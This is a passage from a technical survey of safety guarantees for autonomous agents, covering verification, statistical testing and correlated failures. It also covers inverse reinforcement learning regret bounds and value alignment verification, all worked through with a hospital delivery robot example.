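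Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (*Closing the Loop*, 2026) built CLIPPER, a tool that splits sets in this way and tracks how quantities depend on each other from step to step. They tested it on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables, 10 to 50 steps and controllers of up to about 500 artificial neurons. CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12, compared with eight for CORA, the best existing tool. Four of the 12 requirements were false, and CLIPPER proved six of the other eight. The table shows how long some of the proofs took.

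| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from another car | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robustly trained controller | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Small drone reaching a set height | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |

The robot's four variables are its two coordinates, heading and speed, and the proof covers six seconds of driving around one square obstacle, which is far simpler than driving through a hospital corridor. The robustly trained controller was much easier to verify, so a developer who wants a proof should probably plan for it before training starts.

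Cameras make the problem far harder. Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system that works from images. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them neither proved safe nor shown unsafe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but a simple argument about how quickly the car slows down was enough for 1,105, so analysing the network settled only 11 more.

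Formal verification cannot yet handle the largest networks. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization* (2025) puts the practical limit for reachability analysis at hundreds of neurons, whereas the motion planners it studies have millions. It leaves the planner unverified and has a small, verified controller follow the planned path. The proof then covers how closely the robot keeps to the path and whether that motion is safe, and need not cover why the planner chose the path.

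### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps. A barrier certificate can cover an unlimited number. It is a function $B$ that gives every state a number, together with a limit $c$, such that:

- $B(x) \le c$ for every starting state $x$
- $B(x) > c$ for every unsafe state $x$
- if $B(x) \le c$, then $B(x') \le c$ for every state $x'$ that can come next.

The robot starts on the safe side of the limit and no step can take it across, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For a robot approaching a stationary obstacle, $B$ could be its stopping distance minus its distance from the obstacle, with $c$ set at −0.5 metres. The robot must then always be able to stop at least half a metre short of the obstacle. The first two conditions are easy to check, but the third is harder because someone has to prove it for every state and every action the controller might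 choose.

Every safe system has a certificate of this general kind, but finding one may be very hard. Methods that learn a certificate from a simulator often need to sample the states densely. A grid with ten points per variable has 10,000 points for four variables and a trillion for twelve.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) avoid this for monotone systems, in which raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. Road traffic is an example, since having more cars on a road now doesn't lead to fewer cars later. In these systems, the worst cases lie at the edges of each region, so the method only has to check the edges. It certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

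These numbers don't apply to a delivery robot. The method requires that if a state is unsafe, every state with higher values is unsafe too. A bed in the middle of a corridor breaks that rule, because the robot can pass it safely on either side. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be rewritten as a larger monotone one, but rewriting it alone doesn't make the unsafe states fit the rule.

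### Between proofs and tests

Statistical model checking uses a formal requirement but replaces the proof with random runs of the model. The requirement might be that the robot reaches the ward within 10 minutes and never exceeds walking pace near a person. A program checks each run against the requirement and counts the failures. GS and colleagues recommend this approach when a vendor supplies a sealed agent, because reachability analysis and barrier certificates typically need access to the policy's internals.

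The standard sample size, given in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017), comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate a probability to within $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\alpha$, the number of runs is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\epsilon^2} \right\rceil .$$

For a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) instead bases the number of runs on the widest possible Clopper–Pearson interval, which occurs when half the runs fail. This method needs about 9,700 runs.

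*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on guarantees for teams of software agents, contrasts the 18,445 runs with about 300 for a sequential test. The comparison is misleading because the paper's formula gives about 300 for an agent that never fails and a failure limit of 1%, which is nearly the same as the familiar test of 299 trials without a failure. By the same formula, telling a failure rate of 14% from one of 15% takes about 7,500 runs.

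Sampling can also replace the hardest part of a barrier certificate. GS and colleagues describe a method that fits the certificate to randomly chosen situations and bounds the probability of an unsafe step. If the function $B$ is fixed beforehand, the usual zero-failure test applies, and 299 situations with no violations are enough to show that at most 1% violate the condition. Fitting $B$ to the same situations makes it easier to find no violations, so more situations are needed. In the simplest (convex) case, a function with two adjustable parameters needs 473 situations, the same as a test that allows one failure, and a function with three needs 628, the same as a test that allows two.

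Such a certificate is much weaker than a proof. A robot that takes 600 steps per delivery could meet one of the bad 1% of situations on every trip. The sampled situations also have to resemble the ones the robot will meet, which is hard to ensure because the robot's earlier actions determine where it ends up.

### Combining guarantees on parts

A delivery consists of many steps, and the hospital may have evidence about each step but not about the whole. If step $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, then

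$$\Pr[\text{at least one step fails}] \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m .$$

The probability that a delivery fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that each step fails, whether or not the failures are independent. The sum counts a delivery with two failed steps twice and includes every failed delivery, so it is never too low. If a delivery has 20 steps that each fail 0.1% of the time, it fails at most 2% of the time.

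Multiplying the success rates gives a failure probability of $1-0.999^{20} = 1.98\%$, but only if the steps fail independently. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the steps fail on the same deliveries, to 2%, if no two steps fail on the same delivery. The difference between 1.98% and the 2% maximum is trivial because failures are so rare here, but it becomes large when they are common.

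Combining estimated bounds also lowers confidence in the total. With 20 separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%. The Bonferroni correction restores 95% confidence in the total by requiring 99.75% confidence in each bound. Each step then needs 5,989 clean trials instead of 2,995, for a total of almost 120,000.

Testing whole deliveries takes far fewer trials. If 149 deliveries in a row succeed, this shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 2% fail. Adding up failure bounds for the individual steps makes sense when evidence about those steps already exists, or when nobody can safely test a whole delivery. Even then, the trials of each step have to start where the previous step actually leaves the robot, because a docking manoeuvre that always works from a straight approach may fail after a sharp turn.

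In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper on language-model agents, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply these calculations to a robot that checks on residents in three rooms and brings them water. One layer checks whether the robot's plan is allowed, a second whether the robot is approved to work in current conditions, and a third whether its movements are safe. They assume the layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time.

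| Calculation | Chance that all three succeed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Add the failure rates | at least 77.0% | each layer's own success rate |
| Multiply the success rates | 78.7% | independence |
| Multiply each layer's success rate when the earlier layers have succeeded | 85.7% | records of all the layers together |

The last calculation is exact and doesn't require independence. It gives a higher figure because Bensalem and colleagues assume that the first layer blocks plans that would have caused trouble later, which raises the other two rates to 94% and 96%. All these inputs are illustrative. Bensalem and colleagues also present another formula as a lower bound, but it can't be one, because it gives 83.0% where their exact calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%.

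The example shows how much one weak layer can lower the guaranteed total success rate. If the second layer's success rate falls to 75%, the guaranteed total drops from 77% to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% each brings it back only to 73%.

They also argue that no single check could replace the three, because the relevant information arrives at different times. The robot can't know whether a corridor is blocked until it looks, or whether its movements are safe until it moves. The argument is reasonable, but the claim is partly a matter of definition, because they count one program that runs the three checks in turn as three hidden layers.

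### When agents fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how far real agents are from independence. In their main experiment, two language-model agents handled 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the results. The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B, and the second was either another copy of it or a different model.

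| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different model, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When at least one of the two identical agents failed, both failed 90% of the time. Pairing agents that used different models weakened the association, but their failures were still far from independent. Whether the models came from the same company made no consistent difference. The second agent worked from the first one's output, so the first agent's mistakes may have caused some of the second's failures. But failures also coincided in two smaller experiments where the agents worked separately on the same task.

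When agents tend to fail on the same tasks, the effect on a guarantee depends on how the agents are combined. If both must succeed, multiplying their success rates is too pessimistic. For two identical agents, this predicts success on 38% of tasks, and adding their failure rates guarantees success on at least 23%, but both succeeded on 60%. If one agent is a backup for the other, multiplying their failure rates is dangerously optimistic. A hospital that did this for an agent and its identical backup would expect both to fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Sending two robots by different routes has the same weakness if they run the same software.

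Adding the agents' failure rates gives a valid but often useless upper bound on how often at least one fails. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, their failure rates add up to 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues tighten it by recording how often pairs and triples of agents succeed together. They then search all the patterns of joint failure that fit those records, allowing for sampling error, and report the worst one. For four agents on 717 tasks, the data on pairs alone guaranteed that all four succeed on at least 24.6% of tasks, and adding the data on triples raised this to 41.2%.

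All four succeeded on 53.3% of those tasks, and counting these joint successes gives an exact bound of about 50%. So the method is worth using only when nobody has run the whole team together.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn against fitting a standard statistical model of how failures coincide. They simulated three components whose failures matched the model when components were considered singly or in pairs, but not when all three were considered together. The model's supposed 95% lower bounds on reliability were correct 36% of the time with 250 tasks and only 1% of the time with 2,000, because more data tightened the bounds without correcting the model's error.

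### The gap between the model and the world

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof covers the model and the written requirement, but the hospital needs the robot to work in its actual corridors. CLIPPER's proofs for the navigating robot use approximate equations of motion and check its position only every 0.2 seconds. For the braking car, a network that generates images replaces the camera. A proof that a robot avoids obstacles also doesn't show that it carries the right medicine.

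The proof can also have gaps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, points out that checking a neural network in isolation can't show that the system it controls stays safe over time. It also discusses how to connect automatic verifiers to proof assistants, which check every step of a proof, so that people don't have to take the verifier's results on trust.

Defenders of formal methods can reply that a proof turns a vague worry about the robot into a list of assumptions, which people can test and monitor. Suppose the proof that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle assumes that its brakes reach a certain strength and its sensors detect anything within 3 metres. If the proof is right, then

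$$\Pr[\text{collision}] \le \Pr[\text{brakes too weak}] + \Pr[\text{sensors miss the obstacle}].$$

The hospital still needs statistics, but only to answer simpler questions. To show with 95% confidence that the brakes are too weak on at most 0.1% of stops, a technician would need to record 2,995 stops without a failure. The technician could run these in a workshop much sooner than the robot could make 2,995 deliveries, but the workshop floor would have to be as slippery as the hospital's.

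Monitoring covers conditions that change after the test. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a robot must pass through areas with radiation. A separate safety program adjusts the robot's speed as the radiation level changes and halts it for retrieval if the level becomes critical. Bensalem and colleagues use their second layer similarly, because a guarantee no longer applies once its assumptions fail. In their example, that layer fails 10% of the time, and any danger it misses counts towards the total.

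This reply works only for assumptions that someone has thought to list. If a wheelchair's footrest sits just below the sensor's field of view, the robot may hit it even though every step of the proof is correct. A few weeks of ordinary deliveries could reveal that problem even if no one had anticipated it.

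## Performance bounds from demonstrations

The methods in earlier sections all need someone to define a failure, a reward function or a formal requirement. People often can't do this even for tasks they perform well. A nurse who delivers medicine knows when to wait for a patient with a walking frame and when to go round, but she would struggle to say how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid startling one patient. She can still show the robot what she does. The hospital can train the robot on recordings of her deliveries and then ask how far its policy falls short of the best one by her standards. This shortfall is the regret from the first section, but nobody has the reward function needed to calculate it.

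### Why many reward functions fit the same demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that could explain a set of demonstrations, but that function is never unique. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who puts a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the middle, anywhere on the table, or above a cup that happens to be there. If the cup never moves, a robot can't tell whether the person wants the vase in the middle or above the cup.

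More demonstrations cannot remove all of the ambiguity. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles the regret of every other policy. A reward function that values all outcomes equally makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs a case where the worst-case regret in a new environment has no limit, whatever the robot does, unless the size of the rewards is capped.

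Brown and Niekum fix the reward function's scale by making the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. They handle the remaining ambiguity by estimating how likely each reward function is, given what the demonstrator did.

### Brown and Niekum's method

The method starts with a model of how people choose. It assumes that the demonstrator usually picks the actions that lead to the most reward, and that she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If her reward function is $R$, the likelihood of the demonstrations $D$ is

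$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\,c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards, and $c$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At $c=0$ she acts at random, and at very high values she almost never makes a mistake.

Next, a program draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior, starting from a uniform prior. It takes a random walk through the possible weights and spends more time where the likelihood is high. Brown and Niekum ran the walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves 495 reward functions. For each sampled reward function $R_i$, the program finds the best policy and calculates the regret of the robot's policy $\pi$:

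$$Z_i = V^*_{R_i}-V^{\pi}_{R_i}.$$

Finally, it sorts the regrets from smallest to largest and picks one near the top. The aim is to bound the $\alpha$-worst case, which is the value-at-risk of an earlier section applied to regret. With $\alpha = 0.95$, this is the regret that 95% of the likely reward functions do not exceed. Because the program has only $N$ samples, it goes a little further up the list than $N\alpha$, to position

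$$k=\left\lceil N\alpha+z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\right\rceil,$$

where $z = 1.645$ for 95% confidence. For 495 samples and $\alpha=0.95$, that is the 478th regret. The formula is an approximation, and the exact binomial calculation gives the 479th.

### A worked example

Suppose the direct route to a ward takes 2 minutes but goes through the patients' day room, and a detour around the room takes 5. The reward function subtracts $w$ for each minute and $1-w$ for each patient the cart passes. In the demonstration, six patients are in the day room and the nurse takes the detour.

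The detour costs $5w$ and the direct route costs $2w+6(1-w)$, so the detour is better if $w$ is below 2/3. With $c=2$, the likelihood of her choice is almost 1 if $w=0.2$, 0.77 if $w=0.6$ and 0.015 if $w=0.9$. The demonstration therefore makes high values of $w$ unlikely, but it hardly distinguishes between the low ones.

The robot has learned to take the direct route when only one patient is in the day room. This costs $1+w$, compared with $5w$ for the detour, so the robot is right if $w$ is at least 0.25. Otherwise its regret is $1-4w$. Ten sampled reward functions might give these results:

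| Sampled $w$ | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the ten regrets are 0.12 or less, so 0.12 is a rough estimate of the 70% worst case. For a bound with 95% confidence, the hospital has to use the largest regret, 0.84. That bound is too low only if all ten samples fall below the true 70% worst case, which has a probability of $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%.

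The 95% confidence level accounts only for the error from drawing too few samples, which more computing can reduce. The nurse has to give more demonstrations to narrow the range of likely reward functions.

### How tight the bounds are

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids of 9 by 9 squares. Each square had one of eight kinds of terrain, and the program was not given the penalty for crossing each kind. A perfect demonstrator supplied runs of 100 steps. The table compares the average bound on the 95% worst case with a bound that Syed and Schapire published in 2008.

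| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

Brown and Niekum report that the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The formula in their appendix gives about 11,800 for these settings, but the gap is large either way. Rewards in this task lie between −1 and 1, and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, so no policy can have a regret above 20. With fewer than about 51 demonstrations, the older bound is above 20 and therefore uninformative.

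The comparison is uneven, though, because the older bound assumes much less. It covers every reward function built from the eight terrains, even those that the demonstrations make very unlikely, and it needs no prior or model of how people make mistakes. Brown and Niekum's bound needs both to be right, and in this test they were. The researchers drew the true costs from the same uniform distribution that the program used as its prior, and they set $c$ to 100, which suits a perfect demonstrator. Under those conditions, a bound on the 95% worst case should be correct at least about 95% of the time, and it was correct in 98% of the grids. A nurse's priorities don't come from a known distribution, so the hospital can't count on the same accuracy.

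In a second test, the program had to rank three policies for a simulated car that overtakes slower traffic on a three-lane highway. It had one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. Brown and Niekum compared their bound with a simple worst-case bound. To compute the worst-case bound, they measured how often each feature, such as being in the left lane, occurs in the demonstration and under the policy, and took the largest difference.

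| Policy | Collisions | Brown and Niekum's bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

Brown and Niekum's bound ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last because that policy's preference for the right lane differed so much from the demonstrator's lane changes. Brown and Niekum's bound did better because it uses the demonstrator's choices, and someone who keeps swerving away from cars probably dislikes collisions. But the task had no true reward function, so nobody can check whether 0.85 was a correct bound on the safe policy's regret. The gap between 0.85 and 1.09 is also small for policies that differ by more than 13 collisions.

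### Asking for the most useful demonstration

In the day-room example, the robot would learn almost nothing from another demonstration with six patients, but one with a single patient would test the choice it might be getting wrong. Brown, Cui and Niekum have the robot find such cases itself. It calculates the bound on regret for each starting situation, requests a demonstration where the bound is highest, and repeats this until the highest bound falls below a set limit.

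A robot used this method to learn where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. Before each request, it considered 50 random arrangements of the other objects and chose the one where its placement might be furthest from the person's. In simulation, it made smaller errors than a robot that asked about random arrangements. How much the method helps depends on the task. On grids where most starting points were informative, the method did only slightly better than random requests when the robot asked people to criticise its own runs. On a grid with a barrier, random requests needed about 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the method did to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01.

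*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in this rule. High regret at the pharmacy door may come entirely from a choice the robot makes later, at the entrance to the ward, where a demonstration would be more useful. The paper's method requests the demonstration that should reveal most about where the robot's choices are wrong. The paper proves that this method eventually produces a policy whose regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the first such guarantee for a method that requests demonstrations from someone who makes mistakes.

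They also give an upper bound on the average number of requests this should take. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, $c=4$, a discount of 0.9 per step, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the bound is more than a trillion. In their experiments on grids of that size, a version of the method reached this standard within 50 requests. The proof offers reassurance about the long run, but the bound is too loose for planning how much of a nurse's time to book.

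### When a robot has seen enough

A hospital that wants to stop collecting demonstrations at the right moment has to choose a limit on regret, which is hard when the reward function has no natural units. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the regret by that of a policy that acts at random:

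$$\text{normalised regret}=\frac{V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{random}}_R}.$$

A perfect policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The robot recalculates the 95% worst-case bound after each demonstration and stops requesting more once the bound is at or below the chosen limit.

The percentage is easier to understand than raw regret, but it depends heavily on how badly a random policy does. The fast and careful robots in the first section had regrets of 0.3 and 1.88, when the best possible average was 9.8 points. If a random policy averages 0 points, their normalised regrets are 3% and 19%. If it averages −100 because it does so much damage, they fall to 0.3% and 1.7%. Competent policies therefore look better on more dangerous tasks, and a limit that suits one task may be far too loose for another.

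Trinh and colleagues tested their rule on four simulated tasks: crossing a grid, driving in traffic, landing a spacecraft and steering a robot around a pool of lava. They compared it with two simpler rules. One stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts demonstrations held back from training.

In the grid and driving tasks, the regret rule was almost always right about whether the policy met the limit, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-back rule. The no-change rule needed slightly fewer still, but it often stopped too early because a policy can stabilize before it performs well. In the other two tasks, the regret rule needed far fewer demonstrations than either alternative. Its accuracy was significantly better than the no-change rule's, but not the held-back rule's. Letting the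 robot choose which situations to have demonstrated reduced the number that needed a demonstration by about 13% in the grid and driving tasks.

Trinh and colleagues also calculated that older bounds would need 1.6 million to 3.7 million demonstrations for a limit of 0.1. This comparison is even less fair than the one with 23,146. They put the normalised limit into formulas for raw regret, so the old and new methods bound different quantities.

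The researchers then asked 11 people to teach a robot in the grid and driving tasks, with a limit of 0.3. The participants did not know which stopping rule was in use, and afterwards they rated the robot's policy from 1 to 5.

| | Regret rule | No-change rule | Held-back rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
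| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule clearly saved people work. Its average ratings were also higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 11 people, the study can't rule out that the regret rule's policies were no better, or even slightly worse, than those from the held-back rule. The regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations in this study than in the simulations, perhaps because people choose more informative examples than a program that picks situations at random.

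### If the model of human error is wrong

The bound can be too low if $c$, which sets how much confidence to place in the demonstrator, is too high. Brown and Niekum showed this with a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. The bounds were nearly always correct when $c$ was above 1 and no higher than 10, but were often too low when it was 50.

The likelihood formula explains why. Suppose one action is worth 0.1 less than the only alternative. At $c=10$, the formula gives a 27% chance that the demonstrator picks the worse one, and at $c=50$ less than 1%. If she picks it by mistake, a program that uses $c=50$ will probably infer that she meant to. It then gives the true reward function a very low probability, so the regret under that function no longer counts towards the bound.

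The method can still work when a moderate number of demonstrations contain random mistakes. When fewer than about 20% of demonstrations contained mistakes, the robot in simulations by Trinh and colleagues wrongly decided that it had seen enough demonstrations less than 5% of the time. The people in their study made mistakes in 14% of grid demonstrations and 8% of driving demonstrations.

Habits in demonstrations are harder to deal with than occasional slips. If a nurse always avoids a certain lift because it used to break down, her demonstrations will all agree, and collecting more will only strengthen the wrong conclusion that the lift should be avoided. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone generally can't reveal both what people want and how they fall short of it, and a result by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour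 almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The paper proposes learning the model from data, but that requires examples of behaviour for which the goal is already known.

Most recent work still assumes that $c$ is known, and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a common convention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the formula doesn't really describe human limitations, because it assumes that demonstrators know exactly how much each action is worth, which a new porter who is still learning the building doesn't know.

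If the hospital has to guess $c$, it should guess low. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that underestimating a demonstrator's reliability generally did less harm to what the robot learned than overestimating it. A high guess can also lead the hospital to approve a bad robot, because the regret bound may be too tight. The usual drawback of a low guess is a looser bound, which takes more demonstrations to tighten.

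*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not use the formula. Its method takes a stated upper limit on each demonstrator's regret and keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits. For example, the hospital might state that one nurse is within 5% of the best possible policy and another within 10%. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set of reward functions but never enlarge it. However, the hospital has to justify the 5% and the 10%, and if either is too small, the method may discard the true reward function. The set also contains useless reward functions, such as the one that gives everything the same reward.

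### If the features or the environment are wrong

The nurse and the robot also have to describe situations in the same terms. Suppose she slows down near sleeping patients, but the robot's list of features doesn't include whether a patient is asleep. The program will attribute her behaviour to something on the list, such as the time of day, and the bound can become very tight even though it rests on that mistake. In the driving test, Brown and Niekum included collisions among the features, so the program only had to work out how much they mattered.

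Another requirement is a model of the environment that a computer can solve thousands of times, once for each reward function it tries. This is easy for a grid of 81 squares but not for a robot with cameras. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues avoid most of this work by estimating a distribution over the values $Q^*$ first. The reward function then follows directly:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

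where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount per step. Instead of a full model, the method can use recorded examples of what happens after each action.

On 100 small grids, the method's 90% ranges contained the true reward in 90% of the squares, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method, whose ranges were far too narrow. The method also learned two Atari games from the pixels on the screen, without a hand-written list of features. From 20 demonstrations, it averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a leading method that gives no measure of uncertainty. But Bajgar and colleagues checked the accuracy of the ranges only on the grids, where they also gave the method the correct value of $c$. It is not yet known whether a bound on regret would hold for a robot that learns from camera images.

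A new building can also expose differences that the demonstrations never tested. If the nurse's hospital has only wide corridors, her deliveries can't show how she would trade speed against squeezing past a bed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) addresses this with a method for choosing which environments to collect demonstrations in. The method tries each available environment in turn, then returns to whichever should reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward function that worked equally well across environments. It still requires a known list of features, and if the model of the demonstrator is wrong, the error grows in proportion to how far she is from perfect.

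## Short tests of whether an agent shares its user's goals

If a robot can answer questions about its own goals, the hospital may be able to check directly whether they match the nurse's, with far fewer questions than the trial deliveries it would otherwise need. Brown and colleagues named this problem value alignment verification. They had in mind a kind of driver's test, a short, fixed set of questions that any agent with the right goals passes and other agents fail.

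They call a policy $\pi$ $\epsilon$-aligned with a user whose reward function is $R$ if

$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every situation } s.$$

The agent's regret must be at most $\epsilon$ from every starting point, however rare. A delivery robot would not qualify if its regret were above $\epsilon$ from one storeroom that staff use twice a year, even if it delivered perfectly from everywhere else. As in the first section, the best test is the smallest one that keeps the chances of false acceptance and false rejection within their limits.

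Exact alignment is the special case where $\epsilon$ is zero and the tester tolerates no false acceptance. A few questions can be enough to prove exact alignment if the agent meets some strong conditions.

### The region of acceptable goals

The proof needs a rational agent, meaning one that always takes an action that is best by its own reward function. It also needs the user's and the agent's reward functions to be weighted sums of the same features. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ list how much of each feature to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the user's best policy. An agent with weights $w'$ then prefers action $a$ to action $b$ if

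$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\big)>0 .$$

Each pair of actions in which the user considers $a$ best and $b$ worse gives one such constraint on the agent's weights. With two features, each constraint rules out all the weights on one side of a straight line. The weights that satisfy every constraint form a region that Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. A rational agent whose weights lie inside this region is exactly aligned, because any action the user considers worse is also strictly worse by the agent's reward.

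In the day room from the previous section, the direct route takes 2 minutes and the detour takes 5. Suppose the nurse wants the robot to go straight through if there is at most one patient in the room and to take the detour otherwise. The robot's reward function subtracts $m$ for each minute and $p$ for each patient the robot passes. With $n$ patients in the room, it subtracts $2m+np$ for the direct route and $5m$ for the detour.

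| Patients in the room | Right route | Constraint on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | direct | $m>0$ |
| 1 | direct | $p<3m$ |
| 2 | detour | $p>1.5m$ |
| 3 | detour | $p>m$ |
| 6 | detour | $p>0.5m$ |

The constraints for one and two patients imply all the others, since $p$ can lie between $1.5m$ and $3m$ only if $m$ is positive. So the robot is acceptable if it treats passing a patient as equivalent to 1.5 to 3 minutes of delay. In larger problems, a program can find the redundant constraints by removing each one in turn and checking whether the rest still imply it.

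The inequalities have to be strict to exclude robots that are indifferent between routes. If $m$ and $p$ are both zero, every route is equally good to the robot, so any choice counts as rational, including driving past six patients. That robot would satisfy every constraint in the table if ">" became "≥". A milder case is a robot with $p$ exactly equal to $3m$, which is indifferent when one patient is in the room and so might take the detour when the nurse wouldn't.

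Passing a test with strict constraints proves that a robot is aligned, but an aligned robot can still fail. Suppose the nurse is equally happy with two lifts and dislikes the ramp. A robot that prefers the first lift to the ramp, and the ramp to the second lift, will always take the first lift, which suits her. But it fails the test because it doesn't prefer the second lift to the ramp, as the constraints require.

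### What each kind of question can prove

The number of questions depends on what the agent can report. In the table, $k$ is the number of features and $d$ is the largest number of situations that can follow from a single action.

| Question | Number needed | What right answers prove |
|---|---|---|
| What are your reward weights? | 1 | exact alignment |
| How much reward do you get in this situation? | at most $k$ | exact alignment |
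| How much total reward do you expect from here on? | at most $k(d+1)$ | exact alignment |
| Which of these two courses of action do you prefer? | depends on the region | exact alignment, if the questions enforce every constraint |
| What would you do here? | no number is enough | never exact alignment |

The tester can get the robot's weights from any of the first three rows. Knowing the reward in $k$ suitably different situations gives $k$ equations for the $k$ unknown weights. If the tester knows total expected rewards instead, subtracting them with the formula from the previous section gives the reward in each situation. With five features and at most three possible outcomes per action, this takes up to 5 questions from the second row or 20 from the third. The tester can then check the weights against the constraints with simple arithmetic, without working out how the robot would behave.

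Each answer to a preference question gives one constraint on the weights but doesn't reveal them. In the day-room example, two questions are enough. The hospital asks whether the robot would rather take 5 minutes or take 2 minutes and pass one patient, then repeats the question with two patients. If the tester instead asks about randomly chosen pairs of routes, Brown and colleagues expect the number of questions to grow only with the logarithm of the precision required.

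Testing an agent's goals takes fewer questions than learning them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses the same geometry to find the weights that a person wants. The person chooses between two invented outcomes, picked so that either answer removes about half of the remaining region. For $n$ features, this takes on the order of $n\log\kappa$ questions, where $\kappa$ grows with the precision. Suppose the robot's ratio of $p$ to $m$ could be anything from 0 to 8. Finding it to within 0.1 takes seven questions, but checking that it lies between 1.5 and 3 takes only two.

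Questions about actions are the weakest kind, although they are often the only kind a sealed agent can answer. No finite number of them can establish exact alignment (see the first section), because an agent that acts at random might happen to choose a best action every time the tester asks. A robot that goes wrong on 1% of its choices has a 5% chance of getting 299 in a row right, so the tester must fall back on the zero-failure test from the section on fixed numbers of trials. This proof assumes that the tester sees only the chosen actions. If the agent disclosed the probability of every action, checking each situation once would be enough, provided the number of situations was finite.

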